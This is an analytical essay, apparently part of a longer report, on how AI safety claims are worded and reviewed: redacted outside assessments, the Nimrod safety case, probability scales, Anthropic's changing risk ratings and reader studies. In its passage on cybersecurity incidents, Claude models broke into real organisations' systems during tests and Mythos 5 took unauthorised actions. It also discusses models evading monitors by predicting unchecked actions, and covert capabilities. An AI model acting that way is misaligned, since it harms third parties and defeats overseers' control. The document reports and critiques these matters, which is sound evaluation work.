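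Transluce has a six-week pilot to review some of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant further access, though Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in September that outside researchers would get employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. The word "embedded" describes where the evaluators sit, so readers have to check the pilot's terms to learn what the evaluators can see.

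### What readers can check after redaction

Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to publish the evidence. Between August and October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing employee surveys and data on internal performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

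METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also noted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

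Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded and roughly what kinds of evidence it used, but they can't judge for themselves whether most of the best evidence supports the conclusion. This is a particular problem because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers would have lost less if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, because most competent evaluators would then have read it the same way.

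The terms of recent assessments differ considerably.

| Assessment | What the evaluators could examine | What the company could keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review, though it removed nothing |
| METR, at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data and interviews, without unrestricted access | Any non-public information |
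| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents | Non-public information, and all results about models that only OpenAI uses |

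If Transluce's most worrying result concerned an internal model, its public report could include neither the result nor the evidence for it. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see them, but the public will not.

An evaluator who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can at least judge the redactions. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's criteria included how much Anthropic had redacted and whether METR agreed with the public reasons for the redactions.

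Readers of company accounts don't see the auditors' working papers either, but in the United States a public oversight board sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can penalise them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Without one, a reader who accepts a heavily redacted conclusion relies mostly on the evaluator's reputation.

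### The Nimrod safety case

The main objection to "assured" is that the work behind it may produce comfort instead of safety. Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become "rituals of verification", which reassure people without revealing much about what they examine. Safety cases carry a similar danger. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and that engineers should try to show how it could be unsafe.

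The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely touched a very hot air duct. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years. Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

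According to Haddon-Cave, many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left roughly 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", and did not reveal how much work was unfinished at the meeting where its customer considered accepting the safety case.

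The assumption was a clean-run argument, the kind someone might also make from the 3,000 attempts. It was weaker than it sounded because engineers had modified the aircraft during those years, for example by adding the equipment for refuelling in the air. Anthropic's appeal to experience with earlier models has the same weakness because each new model differs from the old ones, though Anthropic doesn't rely on that experience alone.

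Defenders of assurance reply that independent challenge and openly stated doubts reduce the problem. Neither works automatically, as the Nimrod safety case shows. The defence company QinetiQ was the project's independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that its representative had in effect approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. The safety case also recorded doubts as open hazards, but the people responsible for accepting it did not insist on resolving them.

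Outside reviewers have so far challenged AI developers more substantially than this. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but disputed part of the company's reasoning. Reviewers who only wanted to provide comfort would have had little reason to publish either criticism.

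Evaluators still depend on the companies for access. Nordstrom's suspicion of well-paid consultants applies here, though money is not the only possible pressure. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but it hopes for broader access in 2027, which OpenAI will decide whether to grant. Publishing refused requests helps, because refusing then has some consequence for the company. Rules that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, would help more.

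Haddon-Cave also recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to encourage their writers to think about what could go wrong. Anthropic already uses a similar name, "risk reports". For the 3,000 attempts, though, changing the title would matter less than stating beside the conclusion that nobody had established whether the model recognised the test.

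## Graded words such as "low risk" and stated probabilities

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained that they used the term "risk report" because "safety case" might imply they had shown the risk to be at some level fixed in advance. They were only describing how much risk they thought there was, so they needed words for different amounts of risk.

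Graded words and stated probabilities avoid some of the problems with verdicts. Oreskes and colleagues complained that "verified" and "validated" imply an either-or result even when the evidence is mixed. A graded word can reflect mixed evidence and change as the evidence changes. Someone who gives a verdict also makes a decision for the reader. If a chat service has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving someone a dangerous answer this month, a company serving professional chemists and a company serving schools might reasonably decide differently about using it. The figure is more useful to both companies than the word "acceptable" because they can use it to make their own decisions. For the same reason, weather forecasters give a 70 percent chance of rain and let people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

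The weakness of graded words is that two people can agree on one and mean very different amounts.

### Words with numbers attached

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped to lead the CIA's work on such estimates, described what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). When a State Department official asked what odds the analysts had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

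Kent proposed tying a few expressions to numerical ranges. Colleagues he called "poets" resisted because they thought numbers would make judgements look more exact than they were. The US intelligence agencies now have an official scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, their standard for written analysis. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale.

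| Expression | Kent (1964) | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | None | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely or probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | None | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, or exceptionally unlikely | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

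An intelligence analyst can call a 15 percent chance "very unlikely", but that is too high for the term on the IPCC's scale for climate scientists. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is "unlikely" too. A developer who borrows these words therefore has to name the scale. Even that may not be enough, since experiments suggest that many readers interpret the IPCC's words differently from its stated ranges.

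The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high". The rating depends on how much good evidence there is and how far experts agree. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads can give the next toss a 50 percent chance of heads with very high confidence. Someone who knows only that the coin may be weighted, but not which way, should also answer 50 percent, but with very low confidence. A few more tosses could change the second person's estimate a lot but would hardly change the first person's.

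People easily confuse confidence levels with likelihoods. In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC attached probabilities to its confidence levels as well as to its likelihood terms, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Guidance written in 2010 dropped the probabilities for confidence levels. Directive 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

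Both scales would help a developer report the 3,000 failed attempts in the poison-gas example. If the developer began by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, it could write that the rate is "very likely" below 1 in 1,000 for requests like those in the test. It could add that it has low confidence that real requests will resemble them. If it wrote only that the risk was "low", readers would not know which of these statements it meant.

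Neither scale defines "low risk". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and these scales cover only probability. The IPCC uses "low" and "very low" to describe confidence. The scales are also too coarse for catastrophes. The IPCC would call both a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in a million chance "exceptionally unlikely", though the first is 10,000 times larger, and Directive 203 has no term for anything below 1 percent. A useful scale for catastrophic risks would need many more steps below 1 percent, perhaps one for each factor of ten.

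### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic rated much the same risk five times in under a year. This was roughly the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic first called it "sabotage" and later "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

In the pilot report of October 2025, Bowman and colleagues called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic (2025) noted in the full version that the assessment focused on Claude Opus 4 and mostly on evidence from before 20 August. The rating was therefore already two months old when it appeared. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, "very low, but higher than for previous models", and added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards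 to keep risks low.

The April rating shows that "very low" covered a wide range of risk. Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept the same rating, and readers learned of the rise only because the company added a comparison.

In August, Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By then it was assessing Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model that it called Model 2. In September, the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 repeated the "low" rating, which Anthropic again attributed to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures".

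The incidents happened during tests of the models' hacking ability, in environments built by an outside company. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and in some runs it broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for these cases. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, but found no further case as serious.

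On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

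The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January 2026, before Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low" in February. Anthropic changed its rating when it learned more about its models and its own monitoring, and some of what it learned was months old.

In the August argument, as Mowshowitz reproduces it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's individual claims implied that the risk was "very low", but the company chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. Axios' headline reported that Anthropic saw risks "rising", which is a natural way to read a change from "very low" to "low". The IPCC has separate scales for likelihood and confidence for this kind of case. With two scales, Anthropic could have kept the "very low" rating and lowered its stated confidence.

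Anthropic could reply that uncertainty about an argument is itself a reason to raise the estimate, and arithmetic supports this. Suppose a safety argument implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is sound, but the chance would be 1 in 100 if it has a serious flaw. Someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a flaw should put the overall risk at about 1 in 5,000:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

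If the incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 5 percent, the overall risk triples to about 1 in 1,700, even though the models haven't changed. Moving to a higher grade is then correct. But a reader who sees only the new grade can't tell whether the models became more dangerous or the company became less sure of its reasoning. More testing might resolve the company's doubts, but more dangerous models might need to be replaced.

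### Whether anyone defined the grades

None of the five ratings came with a number. Bowman and colleagues explained what kind of event they were rating, but not how probable it could be and still count as "very low". Anthropic's August report defines terms such as "misalignment", "pervasive" and "severe". But Mowshowitz, who went through all 186 pages, concluded that no strict definition separated "very low", "low" and "medium", and that the overall rating was therefore based partly on intuition.

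The grades were already used loosely in the first round. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but described the level of risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" later on. There was little reason to object at the time, but ten months later the main change in Anthropic's rating was from one of these phrases to the other.

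METR's review also contained a better model for graded language. It rated its disagreements as minor, significant or critical and defined each grade by its consequences, so readers can tell what would have earned a different grade even though the grades have no numbers. A significant issue introduced meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion, and a critical one was likely to affect that conclusion. The published version of the review had nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. METR also rated each major claim separately for the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement. These ratings showed, for instance, that METR agreed that Opus 4's contribution to catastrophic risk was very low but found faults in both the analysis and the information behind that claim.

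METR reviewed the August rating that October, in the review that Jurkovic and colleagues based solely on Anthropic's internal report. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. That is a reasonable position, since a flawed method can still produce the right answer. But it is also easy to agree on a word as broad as "low", because two estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred could both fit it. In November METR similarly agreed that the risk from automated research was "low", while finding it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

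Mowshowitz would have rated the risk higher. He accepted that catastrophe in the near term was unlikely, but thought "very low" would be misleading at best, called "low" the minimum, and leaned towards "medium". Part of his case is that Anthropic's argument depends on noticing if its models misbehave badly, but the company did not notice that thousands of test runs had unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a review.

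Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor that somebody plants during training, as "low". This risk is one component of the total, and a total can't be smaller than one of its components. So if "low" means more than "very low", the total was at least "low" regardless of the incidents. Mowshowitz therefore rejected Anthropic's suggestion that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic could answer that the two ratings used "low" loosely, but then readers couldn't safely compare the August rating with the earlier ones either.

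### Multiplying the words

Graded words cause more trouble when an argument combines several of them. In the August report, Anthropic divided misalignment into kinds and treated the risk from each as a product of three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

"Unknown severe pervasive misalignment" roughly means a dangerous tendency that would appear across a broad range of situations and that Anthropic has no reason to think its models have. Anthropic called it "very unlikely", and called catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

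On the intelligence agencies' scale, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent. "Somewhat likely" isn't on the scale, but the nearest term, "likely", means 55 to 80 percent, which would leave 20 to 45 percent of the harm unprevented. Multiplying the two lowest figures and then the two highest gives

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09

or 1 to 9 percent. A reader who saw only "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" might feel reassured, but few people would be comfortable with a 9 percent chance that a dangerous and undetected tendency existed and that nobody would prevent the harm.

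The ranges come from the directive, and Anthropic does not adopt this scale. It also uses expressions that the directive doesn't contain, such as "somewhat likely" and "somewhat unlikely". The 1 to 9 percent range is not a probability of catastrophe, because the calculation leaves out the middle factor, the expected harm. A model could have a dangerous tendency but lack the ability or opportunity to do much damage, which would make the risk far smaller. The eight main claims in the August report include no rating of expected harm for pervasive misalignment.

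On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" means 0 to 10 percent and "likely" means at least 66 percent, so the product lies between 0 and 3.4 percent. The same words give an upper limit less than half the previous one and a lower limit of zero.

Both calculations also assume that the second factor stays the same if the first event happens. Mowshowitz disputes this because, if pervasive misalignment exists without Anthropic knowing, the company's tests and monitoring have already failed to reveal it and are less likely to prevent the harm. If staff would prevent only 10 percent of the harm in that case, the product on the intelligence scale would rise to between 4.5 and 18 percent. Mowshowitz concedes that "somewhat likely" is not a strong claim, but readers can't tell from the phrase whether Anthropic allowed for the earlier failure.

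Anthropic's first claim raises the same problem, with greater consequences. It says its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the methods it uses to watch over them. On the intelligence scale, "unlikely" would allow a 20 to 45 percent chance that they do. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic may have had a much smaller chance in mind, but readers can't tell from the word "unlikely".

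A conclusion that depends on several "likely" steps can itself be unlikely. Suppose a developer argues that its staff will stop a misbehaving model, because the model is likely to try more than once, the monitoring system is likely to record an attempt, an employee is likely to notice it, and the company is likely to act in time. On the intelligence scale, four independent "likely" steps have a combined probability of 9 to 41 percent, which makes the conclusion "unlikely" or "very unlikely". For the conclusion to be "likely", each step would need a probability of at least 86 percent, which is "very likely" on the same scale.

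### The argument over numbers

These problems would be easier to see if developers stated probabilities. Many people think that would create worse ones.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans in the next decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported the estimate, which followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that stating a probability implies expertise. People outside the field, including journalists, assume that "10%" from someone with that job is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one.

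Track records matter because they let people check whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that events given a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. Weather forecasters can build a track record quickly because they learn every day whether it rained. Forecasters of human extinction can't build one, because extinction could happen at most once and nobody would survive to score the forecast.

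Gold's objection is a good one against numbers based only on judgement, but it doesn't apply to every number in a safety claim. The bound of 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 failed attempts comes from counting and stated assumptions, but a figure for the chance that the model recognised the test would be mostly judgement. A developer can label the two differently, and readers should be suspicious if the developer multiplies them and reports the result to two decimal places.

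A group may also be too divided to agree on a single probability. In its discussion of automated research, Anthropic wrote that the probabilities were hard to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". It called very large impacts "at least plausible" once AI can do nearly all the work of research. A single number would have hidden the disagreement among its staff. The phrase "at least plausible" hides it too, because someone who puts the chance at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent could both accept it, much as Kent's colleagues all accepted "serious possibility".

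Giving a probability range for each person would show where they disagree. Suppose the company put a risk at 0.1 to 1 percent, an outside reviewer at 0.5 to 3 percent, and a critic at 5 to 15 percent. All three might agree that the risk was "at least low". The company's and reviewer's ranges overlap, so those two might agree on the probability, but the critic must believe something they don't, and the three could then try to find out what it is. This would work even if none of them were well calibrated, because the ranges only need to describe what each person currently believes.

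Numbers can also show that two seemingly conflicting statements are compatible. Hubinger co-wrote Anthropic's internal review of the pilot report, which endorsed the report's "very low" rating, and the next year announced "more than 10 percent". The first rating concerned the models of summer 2025, while the second concerned a decade of future AI from every developer. Small risks accumulate even if models don't become more dangerous. If "very low" meant a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in each six-month period, the chance over ten years would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Nobody can check whether Hubinger reasoned this way, because the pilot report gave neither a figure nor a period.

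Working out a number also forces people to state assumptions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, one of Anthropic's internal monitors checks a 25 percent sample of certain potentially consequential actions by AI coding agents. A second stage then removes false alarms, and in two cases it also removed most of the true ones. Suppose a misaligned model makes ten harmful attempts, only this monitor is watching, and the second stage discards half of the real cases. Each attempt has a 12.5 percent chance of reaching a human reviewer, and the chance that at least one does is

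1 − 0.875¹⁰ ≈ 74 percent

In Directive 203's terms, that figure is "likely". Anthropic has other monitors, so the real figure could be higher. But a model that could predict which actions go unchecked might make all ten attempts using only those actions, and the figure would fall to nearly zero. Anthropic accepts that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of these gaps. Two people who disagree about whether harm is "likely to be mitigated" can use the calculation to find out whether they disagree about the sampling, the second stage or the model's ability to avoid both.

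Some of these intermediate estimates could also be scored, which partly answers the complaint about track records. Before each risk report, a developer could record the probability that it will discover a serious monitoring failure in the next six months, or that a test environment will turn out to have internet access it shouldn't have. Such events are common enough that comparing forecasts with outcomes over a few years would show whether the developer tends to be overconfident. A poor record would be a strong reason to distrust its estimates of catastrophe, but a good record would be only weak evidence for them, because forecasters can be reliable about ordinary failures and wrong about unprecedented ones.

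Ranges can also be abused. A company that put a risk between 0.001 and 20 percent would almost never have to admit a mistake. But readers could see from the figures that the company knew very little, which they could not tell from the word "low".

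## Whether readers take the words as they are defined

People who favour technical terms think a developer can settle what "validated" or "low risk" means by defining the term at the front of its system card. Critics reply that readers rarely look up words they already know, and will assume the everyday meaning without suspecting there is another.

Researchers have tested how people read such words in climate reports, courtrooms, audits and the names of car features, but have done much less of this for AI safety.

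### Probability words and the number beside them

The most direct evidence concerns the IPCC's scale of likelihood, on which "very likely" means a chance of at least 90 percent. In an early experiment, David Budescu and colleagues asked American volunteers to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and say what probability each phrase conveyed. Their answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even when they could consult them. This suggests that defining a word doesn't ensure that readers take it as defined. Someone skimming a long system card will probably pay less attention than these volunteers, who were taking part in a study of the phrases.

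A larger study followed in 2014, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. One sentence described more frequent heat waves and heavy rain as "very likely". According to Fordham Now, a news site of Budescu's university, only a small minority of participants put the probability above 90 percent, and most put it at around 70 percent. *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, from the Food & Environment Reporting Network, reports that across all the phrases, 27 percent of people read the words as the IPCC does. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the word, the figure rose to 40 percent. The ranges helped most with the most extreme words, doubling the rate of correct readings.

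Where the definition appears seems to matter a great deal. Verma, Howgego and Padma note that the IPCC typically puts its numerical definitions in a separate appendix. Readers of the improved version saw the number in the same sentence as the word, so they didn't have to suspect that the word had a special meaning and then look it up.

Even then, 60 percent of people gave an answer outside the IPCC's range. Some may have understood the phrase but disbelieved it. One of the researchers said that people let their opinions affect their perceptions, and a person who doubts climate science might read "very likely (greater than 90 percent)" and still answer 60 percent. The study therefore probably overstates how many people misunderstood the words, though it is hard to say by how much.

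Participants tended to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones, which would make safety claims less reassuring than intended. If a developer calls a harm "very unlikely", meaning a 5 percent chance, a reader might take this to mean 25 percent and worry too much. Similarly, a safeguard that is "very likely" to hold would sound less dependable than it is. These are average tendencies, and individual readings can vary widely. Juanchich (2020) cites research in which some people took "unlikely" to mean a 5 percent chance and others 50 percent. If the true figure were 20 percent, the word would reassure the first group too much and alarm the second too much.

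These results also don't show how people read "verified" or "validated". Readers can take "very likely" to mean a probability closer to 50% than its definition, but they can't misread a verdict in this way because it doesn't express a probability.

Probability words may also suggest things the writer did not intend. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (Youboox, 2025) describes a University of Essex study of more than 4,000 UK residents. Negative words used by the IPCC, such as "unlikely", made people think that scientists were "divided" or that a prediction was "extreme or implausible". A positive phrase for the same probability, such as "a small probability", had less of this effect. A developer that calls a catastrophe "unlikely" may therefore lead some readers to think that its experts disagree or that the catastrophe is far-fetched.

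Even a reader who has memorised the whole scale could misunderstand the IPCC's likelihoods. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates them with two kinds of statistics, only one of which yields the probability that a claim is true. Dethier concludes that the words express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, as scored by some method. Numbers need a few words of explanation too, because readers can misread them in the same way. The 95 percent confidence level in the poison-gas example describes the test, but many readers will take it for the chance that the model is safe.

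### What drivers infer from "Autopilot"

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. Tesla's user manual describes the steering function as a "hands-on feature". Defenders of the name can add that pilots also have to supervise an aircraft's autopilot, so the word is accurate for people who know about aircraft.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, investigated what people infer from the names of vehicle automation systems. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a nationally representative 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, which covered five names for systems in the same technical category, Level 2. According to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get 'Confused' by Vehicle Automation Technology*, each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at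 random. The interviewers did not mention the brands or describe the systems.

For "Autopilot", 48 percent of drivers thought it would be safe to take both hands off the wheel, according to Digital Trends. The next highest figure was 33 percent, for Nissan's "ProPilot Assist". About 800 people answered for each name, so the 15-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. Six percent thought it would be all right to take a nap with "Autopilot", compared with 3 percent for the other names, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*.

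Tesla objected that the sample did not represent Tesla owners. This objection is fair if the question is what owners believe, but not if it is what the name suggests to people who have read nothing else. Claims Journal (2019) quotes IIHS's president, David Harkey, as saying that the message in the manual "clearly hasn't reached everybody". The survey was almost bound to show this, since most respondents had no reason to have opened a Tesla manual. It measured what people understood from the name without a definition, so it left open how well a definition would have worked.

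A later survey of owners gives more direct evidence on that question. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 42 percent of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, as did 53 percent of users of Cadillac's Super Cruise but only 12 percent of ProPILOT Assist users. All of them could have read a manual, but many evidently did not follow it.

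However, the owners' answers don't isolate the effect of the name. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in some conditions, so its users may have based their beliefs on how the car behaves. ProPILOT Assist had the second most misleading name in the telephone survey, yet its users were the most cautious of the three groups, which its design may have taught them to be.

Readers are less likely to learn from experience that a word about AI safety has misled them. If a chat model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests of a certain kind, and hardly anyone makes such requests, almost no user will see one.

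### Forensic testimony

American courts have argued about confidence words for longer than AI developers have. In 2009 the National Research Council worried that terms such as "match", "identical" and "cannot be excluded as the source of" could have a "profound effect" on jurors.

"Cannot be excluded" has the same defect as "not falsified", because it is true of everyone a test fails to rule out. *Statistics in the Jury Box* describes a mock robbery trial in which an expert testified that a DNA match would exclude more than 99.98 percent of all Caucasians. In a city with a million Caucasians, up to 200 of them could not be excluded. If the test had excluded only half of them, the expert could still have said "cannot be excluded" about 500,000 people. Some of the mock jurors reasoned badly about the percentage, but as a group they were not overwhelmed by it. This is mild evidence that lay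 people can cope with a number in a case where the phrase alone would have given them almost no information.

"Reasonable scientific certainty" is worse, because it sounds technical but has no agreed scientific definition that a juror could look up. The National Institute of Justice's *Uncertainty Ahead* traces the phrase to *Herbst v. Levy*, a 1935 lawsuit about a capsized boat, in which a lawyer asked an expert witness whether he could reach a conclusion with that degree of certainty. No law required the phrase. A draft on expert testimony posted by the Department of Justice (2014) gives it as an example of "invalid or problematic terms", along with "to the exclusion of all others". In 2016 the attorney general, Loretta Lynch, told the department's laboratories to stop using it and prosecutors to avoid it unless a judge or the law required it. The department issued broader guidelines on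 the language of forensic testimony in 2018.

It is less clear that such reforms change jurors' decisions. Samantha Springer, of a university research centre on forensic statistics, summarises an experiment that varied how an expert described a match. Mock jurors convicted slightly less often when the expert's language was inconclusive. Otherwise they convicted at about the same rate, however strong the wording and whatever credibility the expert claimed.

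A verdict is a crude measure of understanding, though. If a stronger word raised a juror's estimate of guilt from 85 to 95 percent, the juror might vote "guilty" either way, and the experiment would record no effect. Critics of technical words could also say the result supports them, because jurors may have heard every version as "it matches". Defenders of the reform don't need to settle this, because an expert shouldn't claim more than the evidence supports, whether or not the claim sways anyone.

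The National Institute of Justice describes an experiment it funded, by Schweitzer, in which a forensic scientist's experience appeared to influence mock jurors more than whether the method had been scientifically validated, though it didn't seem to change their verdicts. If readers of safety claims behave the same way, they will find "validated" more persuasive from a famous laboratory than from an unknown one, even if the unknown one has the better test.

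### The expectation gap

Auditors use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what auditors deliver. In 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided the gap, as surveyed in New Zealand, into three parts. About a third came from expectations that no auditor could reasonably meet. About half came from duties that the public could reasonably expect but that auditing standards didn't impose. The rest came from auditors who fell short of the standards.

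Explaining the word "audit" better would therefore have closed only about a third of the gap. Closing the rest meant changing what auditors did. Similarly, if an AI company's readers expect "assured" to mean that somebody examined the model, the company could explain what it means by the word or have somebody examine the model.

Houston and Taylor found a related gap in 1999 when they studied WebTrust, a seal that accountants gave to online shops. The seal was meant to assure shoppers about a shop's business and security practices, but it raised their expectations about the quality of the goods (recounted in Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, 2025). A definition of "reasonable assurance" would not have helped the shoppers, because they misunderstood what the accountants had examined.

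Readers of an audit opinion on the 3,000 failed attempts could likewise assume that the auditor found the model safe. The best protection is probably a sentence next to the opinion stating what the auditor did not examine.

### Labels and seals on AI systems

Experiments on AI have mostly tested certification labels, and their results conflict on whether labels affect trust. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) found that labels can communicate trustworthiness to users. More recently, *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) and *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) found that labels raised trust. But *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found no general effect, and neither did Tausch and colleagues.

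| Study | Participants | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people | AI systems with certification labels | Labels eased worries about data and privacy more readily than worries about performance |
| Wischnewski and colleagues | An online sample | AI systems with trust seals | Trust rose only among people who trusted the issuer |
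| Tausch and colleagues | 520 people in Germany | A financial adviser: certified AI, formally verified AI, AI with no such information, or a human | No significant difference in trust among the three AI versions |
| de Almeida and colleagues | Three experiments, with 128 people in the first | AI systems with and without a "trustworthy AI" label | Trust rose, and rose further if the label listed principles |
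| Pfeuffer | 100 people | Invented fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light grades | Trust followed the grade |

The experiment by Tausch and colleagues is the most relevant to "verified". Participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest any part of it. One group read that a well-known German inspection body had certified the bank's AI adviser. Another read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the AI worked correctly. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.06 for the certified adviser, 3.04 for the verified one, and 3.16 when participants had no information about quality. Differences this small could easily be chance.

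However, participants felt that they understood the verified adviser better. They rated their understanding of how it worked at 3.30 out of 5, against 2.95 for the adviser with no verification information, although the study had not explained formal verification at any length. The researchers measured only this feeling, so participants may not have actually understood the verified adviser any better. Wischnewski and colleagues similarly found that people understood verification seals least but wanted verification most. The word "verified" may therefore appeal to readers without informing them, which is roughly what its critics fear.

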